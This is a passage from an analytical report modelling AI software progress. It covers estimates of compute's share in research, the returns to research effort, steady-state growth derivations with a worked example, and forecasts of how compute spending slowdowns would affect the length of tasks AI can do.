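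Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Most describe how firms respond within a year or so, and studies over longer periods find higher values, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in these studies, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.

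The last of these objections makes the estimates less trustworthy without showing whether they are too high or too low. Davidson's best guess for AI research is a σ between about 0.83 and 1. This guess rests partly on the view that unlimited labour could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, so it is not independent evidence of how much abundant labour would help.

### Computer-vision papers, 2012 to 2021

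Besiroglu and colleagues estimated both parameters from published research. They studied 136 computer-vision models from the early years of deep learning, 96 for classifying images and 40 for detecting objects. For each model, they recorded how much it improved on the accuracy of the usual baselines of its time and how much training compute it used.

They also needed a measure of the research team's ability, so they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network had to compress all its information about a paper's authors into a single number, which they used as the team's "human capital".

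Across image classification and object detection together, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30%. That makes compute's share, γ, about 0.34 to 0.37. Estimated separately, γ is 0.29 for image classification and 0.44 for object detection. In an additional test, the elasticity of substitution, σ, was close to 1, which supports the Cobb-Douglas form assumed in these estimates, although the test relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1.

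This is limited evidence about AI research today because the outcome was accuracy rather than efficiency. A team that trained a bigger version of an existing model would have appeared to make progress, so the exponent on compute mixes the benefit of experiments with the benefit of scale. The compute figure also covers only the published model and leaves out the trial runs behind it.

As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, the human-capital score has no natural unit either. The estimate of γ depends on the scale chosen. Squaring the network's scores would leave the ranking of teams unchanged, but it would halve the exponent on human capital and raise the pooled estimate of γ to just over 0.5.

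### A labour weight of 0.8 from research payrolls

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give labour a weight of 0.8 and computing 0.2. In a competitive market, labour's weight should equal its share of income, so they used the share of value added that US research and development firms pay to their employees, which is about 80%. They did not estimate the weights from AI data.

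Douglas and Verstyuk then checked the weights against five decades of AI papers, patents, benchmark scores and chess ratings. Computing power doubles about every two years, so with a weight of 0.2 it accounts for one doubling of output every ten years, close to the long-run growth of papers and patents. Benchmark performance has grown faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that this is partly because AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas they treat that share as constant in their data.

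A weight taken from the whole research industry is a poor guide to AI companies, which spend their money very differently. Value added also excludes whatever a firm buys from other businesses, such as time on rented chips. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute, so none of that spending would count towards capital's share under this method.

### What AI companies spend

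The same reasoning works better with AI companies' own budgets. If they divide their research money efficiently between chips and staff, compute's share of it equals γ. Epoch AI has compiled spending at three companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,900, including other costs | 59% |
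| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 142 | 48 | 75% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 183 | 72 | 72% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, and the others come from stock-market documents. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess a very similar range of 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. When γ is 0.67, ten times the labour makes progress 1.5 times as fast in the test case, compared with 2.0 times as fast when γ is 0.4.

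Some of the errors in these shares offset each other. The compute figures include final training runs, which are not research inputs. Removing these runs using Denain and Wu's estimates lowers compute's share to about 70% for both MiniMax and Z.ai. But the staff figures include people who do no research, and removing them would raise compute's share.

A more serious difficulty is that companies may not be free to choose the cheapest mix, because chips and good researchers can be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect what companies believe about the value of each input. That seems right, and those beliefs deserve some weight because the companies have more information than anyone else and lose money when they are wrong.

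The compute line is also becoming harder to interpret because it now includes chips that run AI coding systems, which most of the equations count as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute's share of research spending every year, as a sign of how much work AI has taken over from people. This share would be easy to calculate, but it could also rise because experiments got bigger, or because chips got cheaper and companies substituted them for staff. Telling these causes apart would require separate figures for compute spending on experiments and on running AI researchers.

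### What researchers say

Another approach is to ask AI researchers themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed, partly from poll answers, that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4. Greenblatt gives labour the remaining 0.6, assuming that the two weights add up to 1. A threefold slowdown would raise compute's weight to 0.48, so the result is sensitive to the guess.

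The 0.6 applies to labour as Greenblatt measures it, by how fast researchers work. He counts a doubling of headcount as only a 1.6-fold increase in speed, to allow for duplicated work. In terms of headcount, labour's exponent is therefore about 0.42, almost the same as compute's. This gives a γ of about 0.49, which brings the guess closer to the spending data.

Surveys that ask about constraints in general terms are harder to convert into a number. When Forethought interviewed AI researchers and asked them to imagine a large supply of AI labour, most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress. Yet *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers in universities and industry, found more concern about talent and data than about compute.

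These answers are compatible. Few respondents to a broad survey train frontier models, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who use more compute worry more about lacking it. The interviews were also about a world where labour is already plentiful. If labour and compute are complements, we should expect researchers in that world to complain mainly about compute, even if they don't today.

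Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more precise survey, in which research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The first two answers would show how much each input matters. Comparing them with the third would, in principle, reveal σ. If the gain from doubling both inputs is greater than the two separate gains multiplied together, the inputs are complements.

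The differences would be tiny, though. With λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, doubling both inputs speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41. Multiplying the gains from doubling each input alone gives 1.34 if σ is 0.5, and 1.46 if σ is 2.58. No manager's guess is accurate to a few per cent, so the survey could improve estimates of γ but would need questions about much larger changes to help estimate σ.

### Experiments that restrict compute

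An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. With random budgets, better teams would not systematically get more compute, and a general trend towards larger models would not be mistaken for substitution between compute and labour. A wide range of budgets would also show what happens when the ratio of compute to labour is far from its usual level.

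Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour at random. In September 2026 they were still asking AI companies to run such a trial, and noted that it would be expensive. A cheaper design would replace human researchers with AI systems, since an experimenter can increase their number a hundredfold without hiring anyone. The results would apply to AI labour of that quality, which may waste more or fewer experiments than good human researchers do.

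Scale is the main obstacle. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an idea works at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A trial with small models might show that careful thought can replace most experiments, but not whether this also holds for methods whose benefits appear only in large models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want tests of how reliably improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Those tests would help decide which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth.

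## How fast does software improve in the long run when researchers and compute both grow?

In the Jones equation, lasting software growth depends on growing research inputs, so over several years the growth rates of labour and compute matter more than the amounts a company starts with.

### Deriving the long-run rate

Let g be the growth rate of the software level, A, and g_R the growth rate of research effort, R. Both are continuous rates: a quantity that doubles every year grows at a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that quadruples grows at 1.39. The derivation starts from the equation in its growth-rate form:

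g = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln R

Now differentiate with respect to time. The constant drops out, ln A changes at the rate g, and ln R changes at the rate g_R. On the left, the change in ln g is the change in g divided by g itself. Multiplying through by g gives:

change in g per year = g × (λ × g_R − β × g)

The first term in the brackets is the push from growing research effort, and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. When progress is slow, the push is stronger and g rises. When progress is fast, the drag is stronger and g falls. The two balance at:

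g = (λ/β) × g_R

If β is above zero and research effort grows at a constant rate, g moves towards this value from any starting point. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a whole economy, changing the share of resources going to research does not change long-run growth.

With the Cobb-Douglas form, the growth of research effort is a weighted average of the growth of compute, K, and labour, L:

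g_R = γ × g_K + (1 − γ) × g_L

These weights stay fixed only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. In the long run, the slower-growing input alone determines g_R if labour and compute are complements (σ < 1), and the faster-growing input does if they are substitutes (σ > 1). The shift is slow when σ is close to 1. For example, if compute's weight starts at 0.4 and compute per researcher grows 2.5-fold a year, the weight would fall to about 0.14 after ten years at the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87.

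### How long the adjustment takes

The speed of adjustment is easiest to see from 1/g, which is proportional to the time A takes to double. The equation for the change in g can be rewritten as:

change in 1/g per year = β − λ × g_R × (1/g)

The gap between 1/g and its long-run value therefore shrinks at the rate λ × g_R, and halves every:

half-life = ln 2 / (λ × g_R)

The half-life is the doubling time of research effort divided by λ. If effort doubles every year and λ is 0.5, the half-life is two years.

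The half-life does not depend on the difficulty parameter, β. When β is lower, progress settles at a higher rate, g, so the drag, β × g, ends up the same.

Convergence is much faster in AI than in older fields because the inputs grow much faster. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort on computer chips grew by 6.8% a year. At λ = 0.5, that implies a half-life of about 20 years, so an industry can spend decades away from its steady state.

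If research effort stops growing altogether, g_R is zero and 1/g simply rises by β every year. The software level then follows a power of time:

A(t) = A(0) × [1 + β × g(0) × t]^(1/β)

When β is 1/3, A eventually grows in proportion to the cube of time. It rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive the general solution, which holds for any path of research effort:

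A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β × θ × ∫ R^λ dt

The integral adds up R^λ over the whole period. The power law is the special case in which R is constant.

### A worked example

Take λ = 0.5, β = 1/3 and γ = 0.4, so that the returns to research, λ/β, are 1.5. Let labour grow 1.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's staff, and compute fourfold. In continuous terms these rates are 0.47 and 1.39. Then:

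g_R = 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.84

g = 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.25

At a rate of 1.25, software improves about 3.5-fold a year (e^1.25). The half-life is 0.69 / (0.5 × 0.84), or about 1.7 years.

The table repeats the calculation for slower compute growth. Halving the continuous growth rate means compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The last column multiplies software growth by training compute growth, assuming training compute grows as fast as experiment compute.

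| Compute growth per year | Research effort per year | Software per year, long run | Half-life | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.3× | 3.5× | 1.7 years | 14× |
| 2× | 1.7× | 2.3× | 2.5 years | 4.6× |
| None | 1.3× | 1.5× | 4.9 years | 1.5× |

Halving compute growth lowers the continuous rate of software progress by only a third, because labour keeps growing. Growth in effective compute falls more, by 42%, because the slowdown also affects training runs directly.

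If labour and compute both stopped growing, software would still become about 30 times as efficient over the next five years, compared with about 530 times if both kept growing at their original rates.

The "long run" here is fairly short. After three half-lives, or about five years in the first row, seven-eighths of the adjustment is complete. Few companies could sustain this growth for much longer, because after five years a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year is ten times as large, and compute that grows fourfold a year is a thousand times as large.

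### Forecasting task length when compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues used the steady state to forecast how a compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it indicates a task's difficulty rather than how long an AI system spends on it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

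Besides leaving labour out of research, their model assumes that task length depends only on effective compute and that software progress has already reached its steady state. It also assumes that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Let ε be the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

growth rate of task length = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

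The 1 in the brackets stands for larger training runs, and λ/β for the better software that comes from more experiments. If ε and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from two trends that ε is constant. Task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. They can then make their main forecast without estimating λ, β or ε, by applying the past ratio between the two growth rates to future compute growth.

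They tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes built with much the same methods, so training compute varies while the software level stays roughly fixed. If ε is constant, plotting task length against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

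The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the task lengths were estimated from other benchmarks. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation. Correcting for the Llama models, which all had the same amount of training data regardless of size, raised that to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies task length by 2.8.

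The fit is good, though the lines flatten a little at the top. But this tests only the link between training compute and task length, not the model's more doubtful assumption that experiment compute drives software progress. Whitfill and colleagues accept that other models with a constant ε would fit the same data.

The OpenAI spending projections behind the forecast imply that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For month-long tasks, the resulting delay is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

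The delays also get longer if ε declines as models grow, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In a version of the forecast that includes this decline, the ability to complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

In the appendix that adds labour, Whitfill and colleagues also consider a case where staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves. The growth rate of task length then falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because labour affects only the software part of progress, so it can't make up for smaller training runs.

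The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, who used that number as compute's weight. The weights may have been swapped by mistake, but this makes little difference to the result. With compute initially growing fourfold a year, the fall is 43% with the appendix's weights and 47% with the weights reversed.

Whitfill and colleagues also used their slope to infer the rate of software progress. Part of the growth in task length comes from larger training runs, and they attributed the rest to software. Their estimate is 3.5-fold a year, the same as in the worked example, but its 95% range runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so this agreement only weakly supports the example's parameters.

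In METR's updated task-length data, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days over the full period but 131 days since 2023, so growth has become about 50% faster. Faster compute growth probably explains only part of this. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from a longer trend of roughly 3.3-fold, a rise of about 16% in the continuous growth rate. The rest must come from faster software progress per unit of compute, or from a change in how effective compute translates into task length. Either would break the strict proportionality that the forecast relies on.

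### How fast compute is growing in 2026

There is no single growth rate for compute, because training runs, companies' total stocks and the world's supply of chips all grow at different speeds:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to 2026 |
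| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | To 2026 |
| World stock of AI compute | About 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | Since 2023 |

All of these are Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for training runs, chip sales and chip performance come from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, and the spending figures come from its *Data Insights*. The other two come from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

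The equation uses experiment compute, which nobody reports regularly. A company's total compute is the nearest substitute, so fourfold growth is a reasonable starting point for the worked example. However, total compute also includes inference for customers, which a company with fast-growing sales might expand faster than its research compute.

Training compute has grown faster than total compute partly because developers have lengthened their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has increased 1.4-fold a year and will reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, training compute can grow only through more or better chips.

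The leading companies' compute cannot keep growing 4× a year for long if the world's supply only triples each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and both growth rates held, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their growth would depend on chip production. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of about $1 trillion.

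OpenAI now plans to spend much more than it planned when Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. In September 2025, it projected spending $350 billion on renting servers from 2025 to 2030, plus another $100 billion on backup servers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025). In a July 2026 presentation, the company projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The two totals may cover different things.

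Even the larger total implies a slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. To reach a total of $856 billion by 2030, spending would then have to grow about 1.65-fold a year, assuming a steady rate. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.5-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. In the worked example, software would then improve 2.6-fold a year in the long run instead of 3.5-fold. Software could improve more slowly than that if chips stay scarce. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

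OpenAI's planned spending on training slows more sharply. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total from 2026 through 2030. After doubling in 2027, spending could grow only about 1.3-fold a year within that total, which would give roughly 2-fold annual growth in compute. This matches the second row of the worked example and begins at about the time Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Their expectation of a slowdown around 2028 therefore still looks reasonable, although OpenAI has raised its spending plans repeatedly and could do so again.

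### When inputs change faster than software can adjust

The steady state is the rate of progress that software approaches if inputs keep growing at constant rates. AI companies' inputs have rarely grown that steadily, and a forecast of a compute slowdown assumes that they won't in the future.

Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment period because they estimate that its half-life has been only months, given how quickly compute has grown. In their model, if compute doubles every seven months, the half-life is seven months when λ is 1 and 14 months when λ is 0.5. Halving the growth rate of compute doubles the half-life, so their expectation that it would get only "slightly longer" in a slowdown seems too optimistic if growth falls by half or more.

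Leaving out the adjustment makes the projected delays too long. When compute growth slows, software progress slows only gradually, because ideas have not yet become as hard to find, relative to research effort, as they will be in the new steady state. If compute growth in the worked example suddenly drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the steady-state formula immediately lowers software progress to 2.3-fold a year, which compounds to a 66-fold improvement over five years. The full equation gives 172-fold, a difference worth more than a year of progress at the new rate.

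Because of the same lag, dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort can give a wrong estimate of λ/β. One year after the slowdown in this example, this method would give 2.0, although the true value is 1.5. After a sudden acceleration in inputs, the estimate would be too low. Erdil and colleagues recommend the method only for rough calculations and show that it works best when λ is large. This is consistent with the half-life formula, in which software catches up with its inputs quickly when λ is large.

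Labour may now be changing even faster than compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If these agents do work that researchers would otherwise do, headcount growth of 1.6-fold a year greatly understates the growth of cognitive labour. A steady-state calculation isn't useful when the growth rate changes this quickly, and a sudden jump in labour must be modelled separately.

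The derivation also takes input growth as given, although better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Besiroglu and colleagues include this kind of feedback in their model of the wider economy, where faster progress raises investment, which adds to research capital and speeds up progress again. Growth still settles at a steady rate if the exponent on capital is smaller than β. The worked example meets that condition, since compute's exponent is λ × γ = 0.2 and β is 0.33.

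Growth does not always converge in models with feedback. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, growth settles down under the baseline parameters, but the economy cycles repeatedly if existing knowledge makes new discoveries difficult enough.

Forecasters can avoid relying on a steady state by calculating the path year by year. *GATE* does this, and includes the costs of expanding chip production quickly. This approach needs more assumptions, including that a single planner acting in society's interest chooses how much to invest in AI.

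## Do ideas for AI software get harder to find, and how quickly?

Economists usually estimate the returns to research, r, by using the steady-state formula in reverse:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

In the worked example, dividing software's growth rate (1.25) by research effort's growth rate (0.84) recovers the r of 1.5. Almost every published estimate of r for AI software uses some version of this division.

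The lower r is, the faster ideas get harder to find. After A has doubled, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort. For computer chips, with an r of about 5, that is 15% more effort. For the US economy, it is about nine times as much using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r, and 16 times as much using the 0.25 from Epoch AI's replication.

As with chips, we can estimate only the ratio r = λ/β from a steady trend. An r of 1.5 fits λ = 0.5 and β = 1/3 as well as it fits λ = 1 and β = 2/3, though in the second case no work is duplicated and ideas get harder to find twice as quickly.

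The formula also assumes that β is above zero, so a finite r is not itself evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The evidence is that progress has accelerated far less than effort has grown. Suppose software improves 3.5-fold a year at first, effort grows 2.3-fold a year, λ is 0.5 and β is zero. After four years, effort would be 28 times as large and software would be improving about 800-fold a year. The highest central estimates of the actual rate are around 20-fold a year. Unless extra effort barely speeds up research (a λ near zero), ideas for AI software must be getting harder to find, though how quickly is much less clear.

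### Published estimates

The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to the engine's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed updates. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of about 0.53 to 1.12.

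An advantage of counting tests is that each one combines a developer's idea with the computing time needed to try it. But progress was uneven even in this well-documented case, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks.

For each of four other areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point, the average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They compared it with the number of people publishing on the subject and used it to update loose initial assumptions about the parameters. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives central values of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. None of the four is statistically distinguishable from 1, and Epoch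 AI gives more weight to the chess result.

In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They start from the computer-vision figure and argue that it misses improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency. They think each of these might double r. The adjustments are guesses, and they change only the numerator. If the number of people working on fine-tuning has also grown quickly, the denominator should rise too.

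Eth and Davidson's range also draws on a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7%, which implies an r of about 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". Nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying data barely improved, and few programmers work on improving basic algorithms.

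Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a median of 1.2, again based on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill applied the single-data-point method to counts of published papers and got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The close agreement between the computer vision estimates adds little support for them, because they rest on much the same evidence.

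The language-model result is the most relevant to current AI, but counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision. Their estimates of λ were also above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They accept that the data cannot determine λ and β individually, and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

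Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and compute. They put growth at 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for compute, and gave compute a weight of 0.67, so effort grew at about 1.15. With software growing at 1.1, r is 0.96, about half what they got from papers.

Tadepalli focuses on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Dividing average efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth of 0.86 in the staff of leading companies gives an r of 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency average goes to a study of open-model prices by Gundlach and colleagues, and half to three estimates of training efficiency. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found that the inference compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year. The staff figures start in late 2022, but the price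 data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

| Source | Area | Measure of effort | r | Range | Effort needed after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of updates | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3× |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.6× |
| Forethought | AI software in general | Several | 1–4 | Not given | 1.2–2× |
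| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Number of researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not given | 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Inference efficiency | Staff of leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9× |

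These ranges cover only some of the uncertainty because they mostly take the measures of software and effort as given. Using different measures can change r by more than the width of a typical range.

### Why the sign of φ depends on the unit

As with chips, β for software depends on the unit. Suppose an economist measures software by B, the square of A, which grows twice as fast. The equation becomes:

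growth rate of B = 2θ × B^(−β/2) × R^λ

The difficulty parameter, β, has halved and r has doubled. Since φ is 1 − β, it also changes and can switch sign. If β is 1.5 when measured with A, φ is −0.5, and the economist would conclude that earlier discoveries make researchers less productive. Measured with B, β is 0.75 and φ is 0.25, so earlier discoveries seem to make researchers more productive, even though the history of research is the same.

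Even with more data, researchers therefore cannot tell whether old ideas help or hinder the search for new ones until they agree on how to measure software.

Erdil and colleagues suggest a partial rule for choosing a measure. Given a record of progress X, one could set A equal to X, its logarithm or its exponential, and they recommend the version that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This is a reason to convert chess ratings, which rise by points, into savings of computing time, which grow by percentages. But the rule gives no basis for choosing between A and its square, because both grow exponentially.

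The usual definition of A, based on training compute, is a convention. It is sensible for estimating what a model will cost to train, but it may be wrong for judging whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. The threshold of r = 1 applies only if AI's research output on fixed chips rises in proportion to A. If output rose with A^1.5, an r of 0.8 measured by training efficiency would correspond to 1.2 measured by research output.

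Epoch AI therefore warns against reading too much into that threshold in some of its results. Its computer-vision figure measures training efficiency, and its reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Tadepalli notes that technology has "no natural units" and avoids the problem by defining r through the research work that each chip supplies. This is the right definition for the question, but it makes r harder to measure.

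### How fast is software improving?

Researchers disagree about how fast software efficiency grows, even when they define it the same way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, compares estimates from two main approaches. Some researchers pick a level of performance and track how much training compute models have needed to reach it over time. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date.

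Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Later estimates are often higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year using three ways of analysing benchmark scores. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is 20-fold a year.

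The last column of the table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, as in the worked example with γ = 0.4.

| Source | Evidence | Software improvement per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction errors of language models | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices of open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 1.4 |
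| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks that AI can do | 3.5× | 2–37× | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2–50× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× | 2.8 |
| Scher | Compute needed for a given benchmark level | 20× | 2–200× | 3.6 |

The disagreement over the yearly factor has a limited effect on r, because r depends on the factor's logarithm. Raising the rate from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles r, so the "several-fold" increase expected in Epoch AI's essay is too large.

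Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed performance level can produce absurd results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies that software improves fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. More likely, OpenAI had better software than xAI all along.

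Comparing models from the same company avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers that OpenAI's software improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This comparison may still overstate the improvement if OpenAI used distillation to train the newer model.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources agree closely: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's figure of about 4-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' roughly 3-fold. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch AI's figure is for training, Gundlach and colleagues' is for inference, and Amodei's is a guess.

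Other errors bias the estimates in both directions. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. But most estimates largely miss improvements made after the main training run, because companies publish little about the compute involved. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain of this kind on some benchmarks. Some of the measured progress may also come from larger training runs, which would inflate the numerator of r.

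### Unequal software across companies

Ho and colleagues' 2024 model assumes that software quality depends only on the calendar year, so all developers have equally good software at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) works out what happens when this assumption is false.

The estimated rate of software progress is the yearly improvement of models at a given scale divided by the improvement from greater scale. To simplify, Whitfill measures scale only by the amount of training data. If companies with better software also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to the data. It then overestimates the benefit of data and underestimates the rate of software progress. If companies with better software use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

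Companies with better algorithms could plausibly have either larger or smaller datasets. A company with strong engineers may have both better algorithms and more data, but a company whose algorithms already put it ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for more data.

In simulations based on the actual dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The standard method estimated it at 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These results depend on how much software quality is assumed to vary between companies, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

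Some evidence suggests that existing estimates are too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed, the exponent on data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04 from published models. If selection explains the whole gap, Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate of software about ninefold. Software would then improve by only about 12% a year, and r would be about 0.13, assuming the same growth in research effort.

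Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A ninefold correction also seems too large. At 12% a year, efficiency would not even double in five years, whereas Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies at least a 30-fold gain. A smaller correction is still possible, but its direction is unknown.

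Whitfill proposes assigning compute or algorithms at random. If that isn't possible, researchers could look for events, perhaps a delayed chip delivery, that change how much compute a company uses without affecting its software.

### Which input gets the credit?

The denominator of r, growth in research input, is as hard to measure as the numerator. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by about 23% a year, while staff at the leading companies more than doubled. Using the sector-wide count would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Which count is right depends partly on how much the leading companies learn from researchers elsewhere.

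Leaving compute out of research effort can distort r just as badly. In the worked example, software, labour and compute grow at continuous rates of 1.25, 0.47 and 1.39. With the Cobb-Douglas form:

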